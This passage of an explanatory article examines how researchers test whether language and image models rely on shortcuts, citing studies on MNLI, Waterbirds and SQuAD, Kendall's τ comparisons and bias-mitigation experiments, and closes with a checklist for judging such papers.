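Shortcuts can therefore produce the pattern without any exposure. The study has important limits, though. Most of the new items had only one annotator, and the two styles differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses. The search of the pre-training data sampled two runs of words from each text and could not detect paraphrased copies. The hosted models' training data is secret, so those models may still have memorised MNLI.

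A researcher using a subsampled benchmark could write new pairs for all four cells and compare the shortcut gap on them with the gap on the original test pairs. A small set will detect only large differences. If 168 items were divided equally among the cells, each would have 42, and an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of 15 points. Testing the pre-trained model on each cell before fine-tuning takes less work. Unusually high accuracy on old conflicting pairs compared with new ones would suggest memorisation.

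### Whether a score predicts anything else

Even a valid experiment on one shortcut may not show which remedy works best on another. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods on several benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds, the images of birds on land and water, was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. Models trained in the ordinary way must do badly on some groups, and different methods must get different scores. The benchmark should also agree most with benchmarks that are similar to it, which they call convergent validity. They measure similarity by K, their estimate of how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three, but MNLI meets only the first two and has almost no convergent validity.

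The result for MNLI is less certain than it looks. K depends on the model used to calculate it, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that values from BERT and an image model are not comparable. Yet the test of convergent validity relies on such comparisons, because most of the other benchmarks contain images. Bell and colleagues also tested MNLI with its natural correlations, so a subsampled version with a stronger correlation might do better.

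They suggest choosing the remedy that did best on the valid benchmark with the most similar K. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight test datasets, but it improved worst-group accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 points over using the remedy with the best average across all benchmarks.

Testing on an entirely different dataset does not necessarily reveal shortcuts either. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on another dataset, and the other used how little the model relied on five known shortcuts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order, 0 if half of the pairs are, and −1 if none are:

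| Dataset used for accuracy | τ with resistance to shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Two of the five out-of-distribution datasets were much worse than the ordinary in-distribution test at showing how much models relied on shortcuts. The in-distribution test had some advantage, because the researchers measured that reliance using the same SQuAD questions. But they also found that models trained on the other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts, so a model can do well on new data because the shortcut still works there. Ravuru and Srivastava note that datasets whose creators followed similar annotation procedures often share biases.

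Removing the shortcut may not be enough to make a model learn the task. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested three remedies on six artificial tasks where they controlled all the intended cues. In one experiment, where the only shortcut was a particular word or number, the remedies generally reduced BERT's reliance on it to almost nothing, but this helped only on some tasks. Accuracy at deciding which of two numbers was greater rose from 87% to about 95% with two of the remedies. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing on a task about divisibility and another that required common sense to interpret pronouns.

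Another experiment included a second shortcut that the remedies were given no information about. On the divisibility task, two of the remedies stopped the model from following the known shortcut, but its answers then matched the second one more than 99% of the time, up from 69%. Larger models might learn these tasks, but if the control model also performs at chance, no remedy for shortcuts can be expected to help.

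One can reply that a controlled split is meant to isolate a cause, not to forecast performance in deployment. If two training sets differ only in how often overlap and entailment occur together, and the model trained on the correlated set has a larger gap, the correlation caused the difference. Ravichander and colleagues defend their artificial data similarly, arguing that natural datasets contain too many overlapping cues to test some hypotheses. Štefánik and colleagues also rely on this kind of test, using splits based on known heuristics to judge the other datasets.

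This supports claims about causes well, but not a claim that one remedy is better in general. To predict how a model will perform in use, the researcher would also need to know which correlations occur in that setting, how strong they are, and which other shortcuts the model has learned.

### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Does the paper give the predictivity of every heuristic, including the held-out ones, in the final training data?
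2. Is there a control arm of the same size, and did the researchers compare topic, length and other features within each label?
3. Did the unprotected model rely on the shortcut clearly more than the control model?
4. Does the paper report accuracy in every cell, so that a reader can detect guessing or an inverted heuristic?
5. If a model annotated the heuristic, did people check its errors separately for each label?
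6. Did the researchers choose the settings and the final version of the model without using the test heuristic?
7. Does the paper report several random seeds for every method, including the unsuccessful runs?
8. Did the researchers keep related items on the same side of the split, look for near-copies, and test for benchmark exposure?
9. How many held-out heuristics are there, how closely do they resemble the ones used in training, and did anyone name them to the model?
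10. Does the model still use cues that are helpful?
11. If the paper recommends a remedy for general use, did it work on more than one benchmark?
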